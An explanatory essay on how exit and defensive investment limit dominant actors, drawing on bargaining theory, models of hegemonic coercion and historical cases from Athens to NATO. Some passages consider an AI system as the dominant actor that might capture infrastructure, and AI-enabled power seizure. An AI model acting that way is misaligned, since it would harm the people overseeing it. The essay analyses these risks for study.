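# Exit and Defensive Investment as Checks on Dominant AI Actors

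## What leaving and arming are supposed to prevent

Exit and defensive investment are two ways a weaker party can limit what a much stronger one takes from it. Exit is leaving an alliance, market, service or territory, and so withdrawing what one contributes to it. Defensive investment is spending that makes a party harder to coerce, for instance on weapons, cyber defence, or its own substitute for something the stronger party now supplies. Political scientists and economists have long studied both, and artificial intelligence has revived the subject because it may produce dominant actors, meaning states, companies, rulers or AI systems much more capable than those they deal with.

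A dominant AI power might demand things such as land, a military base or a natural resource from a country without the economic leverage to refuse, according to the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026). Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, is referring to countries that do not build their own frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies that own such models use them to develop the next ones and put the revenue into more computing power, so Leicht expects the capability gap between the leader and everyone else to keep growing. A country that falls behind might still get better products and cheaper goods but lose the ability to refuse the leader's demands. Leicht concedes that a lead of a few months matters little where a new product takes 24 months to come off the production line, so the advantage compounds only as manufacturing and testing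 speed up.

Nothing so far explains why the dominant actor would stop at demanding one base. Handing over a base leaves the weaker state with less to bargain with and the dominant actor with more. Any limit on further demands has to come from what the dominant actor would lose if the weaker state left, or from what it would have to spend to take what it wants by force.

### Withdrawing a benefit and raising a cost

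In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something and making someone hand it over. A strong enough country can occupy territory, disarm an army or shut people out, whatever its victims want. But force alone gets only what needs no cooperation. In Schelling's example, a fighter can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until the man complies.

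Exit affects whatever depends on cooperation. Workers, taxpayers, allies and suppliers all contribute something that stops when they leave, and they can leave without physically moving. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), which formally restates the economist Albert Hirschman's ideas about how people respond to decline, counts moving savings out of reach of a new tax, working less, and sending a child to a private school as forms of exit. People who leave do not recover what the other side has already seized, but they stop it from getting more from them.

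Defensive investment protects whatever an attacker could seize by raising what the attacker would lose by using force. It need not interrupt trade or an alliance. How much protection a given sum buys depends on the attacker, since, as Schelling observed, strength is enough or too little only in relation to the opponent's. A network defence that held last year may fail against this year's AI. The capacity to hurt an attacker in return depends less on relative strength, because two sides may each be able to do the other terrible damage even though they cannot both overpower each other. A weak party may therefore still be able to punish an attack when it can no longer stop one.

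Both checks work through what bargaining theorists call the outside option, meaning what a party gets if it refuses the deal on offer. A hospital has a good outside option if it could switch to a second AI supplier with slightly worse software, and a poor one if only one supplier's software can read its records. Because a party accepts a deal only if it is at least as good as its outside option (the participation constraint), the outside option determines the worst deal a dominant actor can get the other side to accept. Spending on a substitute is a defensive investment that works by making exit bearable.

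Governments are already spending money based on this reasoning. Chatham House (2026), the British policy institute, reports that worry about technological dependence is leading more countries to develop their own AI and their own chokepoints, which are stages of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. In *Davos 2026*, an address to the World Economic Forum as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026) compared such measures to buying insurance. He acknowledged that a world in which every country builds its own fortress would be poorer and more fragile, and said that countries pay less when they build resilience together.

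### What makes a threat effective

A weaker party would usually rather not leave or fight, and it hopes the prospect of either will be enough to restrain the dominant actor. For that to work, the dominant actor must stand to lose something it values if the weaker party leaves or resists. The weaker party must also be willing to follow through, and the dominant actor must believe that it will.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* considers a government that has taken something from a citizen. The government gives way only if she can credibly threaten to leave and it values her continued support more than what it took. People who write about bargaining power often concentrate on the first condition and take the second for granted. If the government values what it took more, the citizen can still leave, and may be better off for leaving, but she has no influence over what the government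 does. A government may also depend much more on some citizens, such as engineers, than on others, such as pensioners.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) returns to an older idea, that a country's dependence on a trade relation lies in how well it could find other buyers and sellers if the relation ended. Most empirical work has used observed trade flows as a stand-in for this. When the study removed the trade imbalance between two countries from its data, the estimated power imbalance between them hardly changed. Across a wide range of regressions, including the trade balance raised the explained variance of power by a median of only 0.001. A large surplus or deficit is therefore weak evidence that a country considering exit has leverage, which depends on whether the other side could replace the trade.

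Willingness is a problem because carrying out a threat also hurts the party that made it. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments in Deterrence & Compellence*, defines a threat as a pledge to penalise an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and points out that the threat has to be carried out only if it fails. By then the opponent has already acted, and the party that made the threat may prefer to do nothing. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling took an illustration from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A bomb-maker carries explosives and a detonator in his pocket, and the London police leave him alone. He explains that the explosives alone would not protect him, and that he is safe because the police believe he would use them.

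A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the party making it more than the target. Slantchev rejects the common view that a threat must hurt its target more, which would rule out nearly every threat the weak could make. Schelling gave the example of pedestrians who step in front of trucks. Drivers brake even though a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian.

A threat tied to one dramatic event gives no protection against demands that grow gradually. An opponent can use what Slantchev calls salami tactics, taking steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. A country that would leave an alliance if its protector annexed a province may not leave over a lease on a military base, then an extension of the lease, then a change in whose law applies there.

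These requirements affect the two checks differently. A country can easily convince others that it will defend its own soil. Schelling remarked that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, while Frenchmen did doubt that American troops would defend France. A threat to retaliate is much harder to make believable, especially if the retaliation would come after the defender has lost. A threat to exit is believable roughly to the extent that the outside option is tolerable.

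Even an effective threat may not produce a lasting settlement, because the dominant actor has to promise to stop in return. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasoned that because fighting harms both sides, two rational states should normally be able to find a bargain they both prefer to war. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem, in which one side will later be able to gain by breaking its promise. For example, an AI leader might offer its neighbours a share of future wealth if they leave its data centres alone, but could refuse to pay once it had pulled ahead. Fearon argued that preventive war, an attack made now to stop another party from becoming stronger later, results from this inability to make a binding promise, and that a rival's growing power alone does not explain it.

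### Four relationships

Between states, the dominant actor is typically a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the terms on which other states deal with it. Exit here means leaving an alliance or a trading network, and defensive investment covers armaments and domestic industry. Carney spoke for the middle powers, states with real resources that are neither the United States nor China. He argued that when these countries negotiate with a hegemon one at a time, they compete with each other to be the most accommodating. States start from unequal positions in AI computing power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. US allies felt the imbalance in 2026, when they lost access to frontier models.

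Companies can hold similar power over their customers and over governments. A customer can exit by changing supplier, and may invest defensively by running its own system. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. It is sometimes unclear whether the company or the government is dominant. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. But the Pentagon was still able to label the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk while using its model in military operations.

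Rulers depend on citizens for political support, investment and work. Citizens can withhold these or emigrate, and they can build institutions and hold resources that make them harder to repress. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* explains that when citizens have nowhere to go, a government that needs them can ignore them as safely as one that does not, so a quiet population reveals little about how strong its ruler is. AI could reduce rulers' need for citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a warning by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a single person might command millions of superintelligent systems (hypothetical AIs that surpass humans in every field), all helping that person seize power.

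The dominant actor might also be an AI system, with humans as the weaker party. Human exit would then mean no longer supplying the electricity, chips, labour or permissions that the system uses, and defensive investment would include securing infrastructure it might try to capture. Threats may not work on such a system. Schelling noted that one cannot coerce an unmanned vehicle by threatening to damage it, because coercion requires a target that has something to lose. Humans would need to know what the system was trying to achieve and which of their contributions it could not replace.

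### Two expectations about a large lead

People who think about advanced AI usually call a lead that would defeat both checks a decisive strategic advantage. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has this advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A state that could destroy all its rivals' nuclear weapons before they were fired might have such an advantage, and a lead in economic growth might also provide one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard is relative, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

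Many writers expect domination to provoke too much resistance to last. Carney said that "hegemons cannot continually monetize their relationships" because allies will diversify and look for other partners. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reaches a related conclusion through economic analysis. Countries under pressure adopt policies that insulate them from the hegemon, and a hegemon can do better by committing to limit its coercion, so that others still want to join its network. Resistance can also be violent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It calls it doubtful that two competing nuclear powers would do so readily, but does not rule it out.

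The opposing view is that with a large enough lead in AI, the leader would no longer have to care about these consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, though the paper adds that other analysts are less worried. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how a state with superintelligence could forcibly halt every other AI programme, and so prevent the investment that might have restrained it. Segal concedes that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers may never catch up.

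Much of the disagreement is about how much time rivals would have to respond. *Will there be an AI hegemon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a hegemon as an entity with so much economic or political power that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain it, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's complete domination. The post predicts that, given enough warning, threatened parties will combine even with bitter rivals, and that a ten-year transition to superintelligence is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a fast one. An actor escapes this check if its power becomes self-sustaining before the others have recognised the danger and organised.

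The rest of the disagreement is about what a leader would still need from other people. Leicht thinks that an AI that could design a cure for cancer would still need someone to run the trials and build the factories, which Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at. He also thinks that the United States would have every incentive to bring that work home.

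## How the option to leave limits what a dominant party can take

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, voting or protesting. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, often leave first. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping them around long enough to speak up.

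One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries but did not improve its service for the customers who stayed. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to worry about losing customers, and the customers with the strongest complaints had already switched to lorries.

Unlike Hirschman, bargaining theorists offer formulas for how much a weaker party can keep, given what it could get elsewhere. The formulas give different results depending on how the two sides negotiate.

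### Dividing 100

Suppose a dominant party and a weaker party can produce 100 together. If they fail to agree, the weaker party gets 30 elsewhere and the dominant party gets nothing.

If the dominant party can make a single final offer, it offers 30, or slightly more, and keeps 70. The weaker party can get more than this minimum under other forms of bargaining. In an example from the economist Abhinay Muthoo, an academic who has a job offer from one university will accept a post at another only if it pays at least as much, but may be able to negotiate a higher salary.

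Another common assumption is that the parties split the gain from agreeing equally. Agreement adds 70 to the 30 that the weaker party could get alone, so each side takes 35 of the gain and the weaker party ends up with 65. The dominant party ends up with less because it would have nothing without a deal.

Negotiators often make offers and counter-offers, a process the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled in 1982. In his model, the parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie worth 100, which keeps only a fraction d of its value after each round of delay. A party that rejects an offer proposes next, so the current proposer has to offer it d times what a proposer receives. If the proposer's share is p, then p + dp = 100, which gives p = 100/(1 + d). With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 and the other side gets 47.4. As both parties become more patient, d approaches 1 and both shares approach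 50.

An outside option worth 30 does not raise the weaker party's share if it can get about 50 by continuing to bargain. The weaker party could threaten to leave unless it got 65, but the dominant party would know that the weaker party would do worse by leaving. If the outside option were worth 60, the weaker party would leave rather than accept 50, so the dominant party would have to offer 60. Economists call this the outside option principle.

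| Weaker party's outside option | It gets, from a final offer | It gets, from an equal split of the surplus | It gets, from alternating offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 45 | 45 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised economists for routinely adding half the surplus to the outside option. In their experiment, the outside option principle predicted the results better than this method did.

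The principle is less secure when the alternative is another party who can also haggle. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two buyers who value the good at different amounts. The principle predicts a price of 50 if the values are 100 and 30, and a price of 70 if they are 100 and 70. But Abreu and Manea find that rational and very patient players could settle on any price from half the higher value up to all of it. The players might also waste time, or the good might go to the buyer who values it less.

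Adding half the surplus does make sense if the weaker party receives its 30 during the dispute. A country whose own payment system keeps running during the talks loses less from each week of delay than one that would have to break off the talks to sign with another supplier. If both sides bargain patiently, the first country gets 65 and the second only 50, even if their alternatives are equally good.

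The benefit of improving an alternative also depends on how the parties bargain. Raising the alternative's value from 30 to 45 gains the weaker party 15 if the dominant party makes a final offer, 7.5 if they split the surplus equally, and nothing if they alternate offers. A better alternative is therefore most valuable against an actor that can refuse to negotiate. A hegemon dealing with many small countries may well be able to do this, since reopening one deal would encourage the other countries to ask for the same.

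### Secession as a limit on taxation

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith applied similar reasoning to government in a 1987 article on secession. They considered a ruling group that taxes everyone else partly for its own benefit. Even if taxpayers have nowhere to emigrate to, some of them could together form their own state where they already live, which Buchanan and Faith called internal exit. The rulers can raise taxes only to the point where those taxpayers would do equally well on their own.

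Suppose a region pays taxes to a central government and receives courts, policing and defence in return. Its share of the cost of these services is 12. Running them alone would cost it 20, because it would no longer share the expense with the rest of the country. The rulers can charge the region up to 20 before it would do better to leave, so they can keep up to 8. A larger or richer region could run its own services at a lower cost per person, so the rulers would have to tax it more lightly.

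Rota Graziosi (2003) argues in *The theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)* that the original article erred by ignoring how separation affects markets and therefore private incomes. If a new border would cost the region 10 in lost trade, the most that the rulers can charge rises from 20 to 30. Economic integration can therefore make a region both richer and easier to exploit. The limit also applies only if the rulers would let the region leave or would find it too expensive to hold by force.

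An exit option can also shrink the total available to divide. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, models a union of governments that is productive only if its members obey common rules, and they obey only if they expect to be punished for cheating. A member with a moderately good alternative would rather leave than accept a severe punishment. The union can then enforce less compliance, so it produces less for everyone, including the member with the alternative. Bednar finds that an exit option makes governments better off only if it is better than membership, and that options of moderate value make them worse off.

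### How a hegemon uses access

Clayton and colleagues extend the reasoning to a world economy in which both sides can change the outside option before they bargain. Their simplest model has one hegemon and many identical foreign countries. Banks in each country need financial services, such as a way to make payments, and can buy them from the hegemon or at home. The hegemon's service improves as more banks around the world use it, and a home service improves as more domestic banks use it.

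Each government first sets taxes and subsidies that steer its own banks towards one service or the other, and it cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes every foreign bank a final offer. To keep access to the hegemon's service, a bank must pay and may also have to change which services it buys. The banks accept or refuse, and production takes place.

Let V be what a bank earns with access to the hegemon's service before paying the hegemon T, and let V° be what it would earn after refusing to pay. The bank accepts if V − T is at least V°, which is the participation constraint. The hegemon sets T equal to V − V°, so the bank keeps V°, just as the weaker party kept 30 when it faced a final offer. Clayton and colleagues assume that each bank is too small to affect the network, so cutting off a bank that refuses costs the hegemon nothing and the threat to do so is credible.

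The hegemon collects the difference between V and V°, so it gains by raising V or lowering V°. It raises V by getting more banks to use its service, which benefits the other users too. It lowers V° by asking banks to use less of the home service. Each bank considers only its own loss from complying, but as more banks comply, the home service shrinks and becomes less useful to any bank that might refuse the next demand. As a result, the world uses the hegemon's service more than is efficient.

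In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) give the example of the United States threatening firms in a small European country with export controls unless they stop using equipment from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Every firm that gives in makes the equipment less attractive to the rest. The country's government would take that effect into account, so it would be harder to exploit than the firms one by one. But pressing the government also has an advantage, because export controls might hurt only firms that had no interest in Huawei, and the government can respond to that harm by getting other firms to stop using the equipment. Clayton and colleagues find that the dominant country tends to prefer pressing firms when the rival technology depends heavily on scale, and pressing the government when the dominant country has more to lose from the technology's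 use.

A hegemon can also create dependence by selling cheaply. In a variant of their main model, Clayton and colleagues suppose that the hegemon wants political concessions, such as votes at the United Nations. For example, an ordinary exporter with market power might charge 2 for a good that costs 1 to make. If the hegemon values a concession twice as much as the other country loses by making it, and the buyers' governments do not tax the good, their formula gives the hegemon a best price of about 0.67. The hegemon accepts a loss on each sale because the sale makes its threat to cut off supply more powerful. They suggest that China could have a similar reason to subsidise its manufactured exports.

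### Why countries build substitutes, and what it costs them

A government that expects the hegemon to eventually take everything above V° tries to make V° as large as possible, even if that lowers V. In the simplest model, the best policy is to subsidise the home service and ban the hegemon's altogether, because any use of the hegemon's service would draw users away from the home alternative, and the hegemon would take the benefit anyway. The government has to do this before it loses access, because it could not build a financial system in time afterwards. The same reasoning applies to sovereign AI programmes, which fund domestic alternatives to foreign models.

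A simplified example shows what goes wrong when every country builds its own system. Ten countries could share a payment system that gives each of them 10 for every country using it, or 100 each if all ten join. A home system is worth 40 to a country that relies on it and 20 to one that has neglected it. A country that joins the shared system neglects its own, so the hegemon can take 80 of the 100 and leave it with 20. Each country does better by building its own system and keeping 40. If all ten do so, each gets 40 instead of a possible 100, and the hegemon collects nothing.

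One country's departure also hurts the others. After the first leaves, the shared system is worth 90 to each remaining member, and the hegemon finds it harder to persuade them to use it. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their simplest model, every foreign country would be better off if no hegemon could coerce anyone, and the hegemon would be no worse off, because it already receives no payments in the fragmented world.

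The paper treats complete separation as an extreme case. In its more general model, governments still favour domestic alternatives, but intervention is worthwhile only where it changes prices or other firms' productivity. Subsidising a substitute that would never benefit from scale does little to improve a country's bargaining position.

### How much power the United States and China have

Clayton and colleagues estimate a hegemon's power over a country as the share of profits that the country's firms would lose if the hegemon stopped supplying them. They assume that firms can switch to the remaining suppliers, so the estimates cover the medium term and exclude the disruption of the first weeks. They use trade and production data for 2019. For the American coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and several other allies, they assume that all members join the cut-off.

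| Target | United States alone | China alone | American coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 | 2.9 | 25.7 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 7.8 | 34.0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 4.9 | 37.2 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| India | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| China | 0.6 | – | 4.2 |

*Estimated loss of profits in log points, which are close to percentages when small. Source: Clayton and colleagues.*

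China's estimated power over the United States is 1.0. Almost all Chinese power comes from manufactured goods. China's estimated power over Vietnam, for example, is 6.8, and finance accounts for less than 0.1 of that. American power depends much more on finance, which accounts for 3.8 of the 13.8 estimated for Mexico. When allies join the United States, finance accounts for 26.6 of the 37.2 estimated for the United Arab Emirates.

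These are losses of profit, and the loss of national income would be much smaller. In one version of the model, profits are a fifth of income, so Mexico would lose about 2.6 percent of its income. That is roughly the most the United States could extract by threatening to withhold its exports. Tariffs on Mexican goods or military pressure would add to that.

The estimates also depend on how easily firms can replace one supplier with another, which economists find hard to measure. If American financial services were easier to replace than assumed, US financial power would fall quickly. The main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services into one category, which hides narrow dependencies such as rare earths. A more detailed version has 45 sectors, but it uses a default value for computer and information services because there was no estimate of how easily they can be replaced. The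 results are therefore a poor guide to how much a country depends on foreign AI.

### Why the last few percent matter most

A hegemon's power rises much faster than its market share as it approaches a monopoly. In the simplest case, a firm buys a single basket of inputs from several suppliers. Let s be the share of spending that goes to suppliers the hegemon controls. Let e, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily the firm can replace one supplier with another, with higher values meaning easier replacement. Losing the hegemon's suppliers multiplies the cost of the basket by

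(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)).

The term 1 − s is the part of the basket that remains, and the exponent reflects how poorly the remaining suppliers replace what was lost. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and non-financial services, and 1.78 for finance.

| Share the hegemon controls | Cost multiple, e = 6 | Cost multiple, e = 3 | Cost multiple, e = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
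| 85% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |

With an elasticity of 3, reducing the hegemon's share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiple by 1.9. Reducing the share by another 35 points, to 50 percent, lowers the multiple by only 1.2. The multiples apply to one basket of foreign inputs, and the effect on a whole economy is smaller because firms can also buy at home. Foreign finance, for example, is on average 17 percent of a country's spending on finance, which is about 5 percent of all spending on inputs.

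A country can gain considerable security without cutting itself off if it concentrates its efforts on inputs that a hegemon almost monopolises. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival supplier with a tenth of the market could protect a small or medium-sized economy from much of the American coalition's pressure without gaining comparable power itself. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Hirschman similarly called it an elementary defensive principle for small countries to avoid trading too much with any one great power.

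Russia may be an example. After Western countries imposed sanctions in 2014, it built its own system for sending payment messages between banks. On one reading of the data, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services then fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and Russia also spent relatively less on foreign finance. Together these changes would have roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Clayton and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why later financial sanctions had a muted effect. The evidence is weak, however, because much of the data consists of statistical estimates and one of the alternative series shows only a slight decline.

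### When a hegemon gains by taking less

In the ten-country example, suppose the hegemon promises never to take more than 10 from each member. A country that joins keeps 90 and one that builds its own system keeps 40, so all ten join. The hegemon collects 100 in total, whereas it would have collected nothing without the promise.

Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for their simplest model, in which the hegemon commits to taking a fixed, sufficiently small fraction of what firms earn with access to its network. Foreign governments then allow its services in, and their use reaches the level it would if no hegemon existed. Foreign countries do better than under fragmentation but worse than they would without a hegemon, because they still pay the hegemon. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as commitments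 of this kind, which would make the liberal trading order a way of exercising American power.

The proof assumes a single hegemon facing a very large number of small, identical countries. It also covers only cases where the hegemon's service is enough better than the home alternative that firms would rather pay than refuse. In the general model, the best fraction to promise depends on how strongly other countries would otherwise protect themselves. Most importantly, the promise has to be binding, and the model does not explain what would stop an actor with overwhelming power from breaking it.

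The hegemon's restraint also depends on the other countries having a valuable alternative. If a home system were worth only 5, a country would join even if it expected the hegemon to take 90 of its 100. The hegemon would then give up 80 per country by promising to take only 10, without attracting any additional countries.

In *Comment*, a response to a survey article by the same three economists, the political scientist Jeffry Frieden (2026) also describes the postwar institutions as commitment devices that assured other countries the United States would not unduly exploit its position. But he notes that the Trump administration appears to think the system does not serve American interests well enough. He doubts that outsiders can work out how much any government values geopolitical gains. A government's behaviour is a poor guide, because governments act strategically and different groups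 within a country define its security differently. A weaker country may therefore be unable to calculate in advance how much its resistance must hurt the hegemon before the hegemon gives up.

Frieden also stresses that coercion hurts the country doing it. Export controls shut its own firms out of profitable markets, and tariffs tax its consumers. A good that the target badly needs may be especially profitable for the hegemon's exporters, who will then lobby against withholding it. The simplest model leaves out these losses, so estimates of what a target would lose from a cut-off probably overstate how much a hegemon can obtain.

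Whether a threat works also depends on the target's internal politics. Frieden argues that if the target's army is blocking a concession, general sanctions may achieve little, while a threat to cut military aid could work because it affects the people who hold the veto. A country's ability to find substitutes can also change. He points out that Nazi Germany developed polyurethane to replace rubber and methadone to replace opium.

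Departures from a hegemon's network could also accelerate because of domestic politics. As a network grows, businesses that benefit from it gain influence at home and press their governments to stay. Frieden warns that this process can reverse, with each departure making the next more likely.

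## What past hegemons did when allies left or built their own systems

A hegemon that expects one departure to encourage others has a reason to stop the first. In about 470 BC, the island of Naxos left the alliance of Greek cities that Athens led against Persia, and the Athenians besieged it and forced it to rejoin. According to Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), this was the first time Athens broke the alliance's terms by subjugating a member, and the other members were later subjugated too.

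Members of the Delian League owed Athens either ships or money. Most chose to pay, because their men did not want to serve far from home. Athens spent the money on its own navy, which it sent against cities that later revolted. The cities that had paid had neither the resources nor the experience to fight back.

Thasos, a richer island, still had warships when it revolted a few years later in a dispute over a mine and some markets on the mainland. Athens defeated its fleet and besieged the city. The Thasians asked Sparta, the other great power in Greece, to invade Athenian territory, and Sparta secretly agreed. But an earthquake struck Sparta and its serfs rebelled, so no help came. Thucydides records that Thasos surrendered in the third year of the siege. It had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships, pay tribute and give up the mine. Athens could therefore take by force much of what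 Thasos had to offer.

### Hungary and Albania

The Soviet Union responded very differently to different members of the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with Eastern Europe. On 21 October 1956 the Presidium, the small group that ran the Soviet Communist Party, discussed Poland, where a new party leader had just taken over against Soviet wishes. In *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956), the party official Vladimir Malin recorded that Nikita Khrushchev advised patience and everyone agreed not to send troops. The new leader kept Poland in the pact.

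When an uprising began in Hungary two days later, the Presidium did send troops into Budapest, but the fighting continued and Soviet leaders turned to conciliation. On 30 October, according to the Wilson Center's translation of Malin's notes, Khrushchev proposed a declaration on withdrawing Soviet troops from Eastern Europe. By the next day he had changed his mind. According to the notes, he argued that leaving would look weak and encourage the Western powers. Britain and France had just attacked Egypt, and he warned, "To Egypt they will then add Hungary." He also said his own party would not accept a withdrawal and predicted that an invasion would not lead to a large war.

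The notes don't mention anything Hungary produced. Hungary mainly contributed territory between the Soviet Union and neutral Austria, which an army can hold without the inhabitants' cooperation. On the same day, the Hungarian prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that he had opened talks on leaving the pact, which may have influenced Khrushchev. Soviet troops attacked again on 4 November, this time in a full-scale invasion, and installed a new government.

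Albania had no border with any other Warsaw Pact member. It contributed a naval base at Vlora, which gave Soviet submarines access to the Mediterranean, and it relied on Soviet grain, loans, weapons and technicians. When its leader, Enver Hoxha, sided with China against the Soviet Union in 1960, Soviet leaders tried to use that reliance to bring him back to talks. According to Andrey Edemskiy's *Additional Evidence on the Final Break between Moscow and Tirana in 1960–1961* (2019), which draws on Russian archives, they suspended military supplies in December 1960. In March 1961 they decided to grant no new loans and to bring most of their technicians home by the end of the year.

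Soviet pressure failed because Albania could turn to China. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, Comrade Abdyl Kellezi with Comrade Zhou Enlai* (1961) records that Zhou, the Chinese premier, discussed economic and military aid with an Albanian envoy on 20 April 1961. China and Albania signed a trade agreement three days later. China also made harsher measures riskier for the Soviet Union. In February, the Presidium member Anastas Mikoyan had warned that the Chinese would accuse Moscow of pressuring a small country.

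The Soviet navy withdrew eight submarines from Vlora and gave up the base. Soviet leaders may have considered other methods. In May 1961 Albania tried the head of its navy and several other officials for plotting with Greece and Yugoslavia, but Edemskiy reports rumours that they were really suspected of planning a pro-Soviet coup. Albania did not formally leave the pact until 1968, according to *Overview of Italian Government's Stance on Albania's Withdrawal from Warsaw Treaty*. A few weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia, which had not tried to leave.

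### France and New Zealand

In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that France would withdraw from NATO's integrated military command and that foreign forces had to leave French soil. France's main contribution to NATO was its land and location. American supplies for West Germany crossed France from the Atlantic to the Rhine, and NATO had its headquarters there. According to the congressional auditors' report, GAO's *Movement of American Forces from France (Operation FRELOC)* (1968), the United States had to move about 70,000 people and over 800,000 tons of supplies, and evacuate some 190 installations in which it had invested about $565 million.

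The United States could not have kept its forces in France against de Gaulle's wishes without occupying an ally. In ADST's *France Has de Gaulle to Withdraw from NATO* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, John Leddy, the State Department official responsible for Europe, recalled that nobody thought the United States could stay. The argument in Washington was about whether to punish France. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, wanted to retaliate in every way possible. But George Vest, another diplomat, told Acheson that most European governments would not join in, and President Lyndon Johnson rewrote a hostile draft reply into a polite one. Johnson thought attacking de Gaulle would only make the French more stubborn.

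The move went fairly well. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, judged that the military had moved "at moderate cost", according to *March*, a history published by EUCOM, the US military command in Europe. But the US Army lost track of $107 million worth of stock through a computer error, and GAO reported an estimate that finding the last $75 million worth would take five years. Supply lines also now ran parallel to the likely front, which made them easier to cut in an attack.

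France also remained in the alliance and kept contributing to it. De Gaulle promised to fight beside its members if one suffered an unprovoked attack. Johnson acknowledged this in his *Letter from US President Lyndon B. Johnson to General de Gaulle* (1966). By 1969 French and NATO forces were again cooperating extensively.

The other allies did not follow France out. In December 1966 NATO gave them more say over nuclear weapons by creating a Nuclear Planning Group. The US State Department's official history traces the group to a proposal McNamara made in 1965, before de Gaulle's announcement, so it was probably not a concession to keep them in.

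New Zealand, an ally of the United States and Australia under the ANZUS defence pact, had even less that the United States needed. In February 1985 its government refused to let the USS *Buchanan* visit because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand history site, the United States broke off visible military and intelligence ties within days and said it would no longer guarantee the country's security. American officials freely admitted that they did not need New Zealand's four frigates or its ports. One told Charles Aldinger that they wanted to remind allies that "a treaty is a treaty" (*U.S. takes stronger line on A.N.Z.U.S*, 1985).

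The punishment was therefore aimed mostly at other allies. It did little harm to the United States and was much milder than it could have been. The administration promised not to retaliate economically, although officials hinted that Congress might be less willing to protect New Zealand's lamb exports. Te Ara's *Second cold war*, an entry in New Zealand's national encyclopedia, notes that most New Zealanders wanted to keep the alliance but also opposed visits by nuclear ships. They could not have both, and New Zealand passed its ban into law in 1987. A harsher response might have changed that choice or hardened it.

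### Communications satellites

European allies also tried to build their own versions of technology that the United States supplied. In the 1960s, the United States dominated communications satellites through Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a single global network. Comsat, an American company, managed Intelsat and at first held 61 percent of the shares. Votes were proportional to shares, so Comsat could block any decision. By 1972 the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 percent of its spending.

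European countries contributed money and telephone traffic to Intelsat, and the United States could easily stop them from setting up a rival because they had no suitable rocket. In a November 1968 memorandum in the National Archives' *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (1968), the White House telecommunications director, J. D. O'Connell, called launch services the one area where the United States could protect Intelsat. He advised against promising a launch even to Canada, because France would then demand one for Symphonie, a satellite it was building with West Germany. He also feared that looser rules would help the Soviet Union start its own network.

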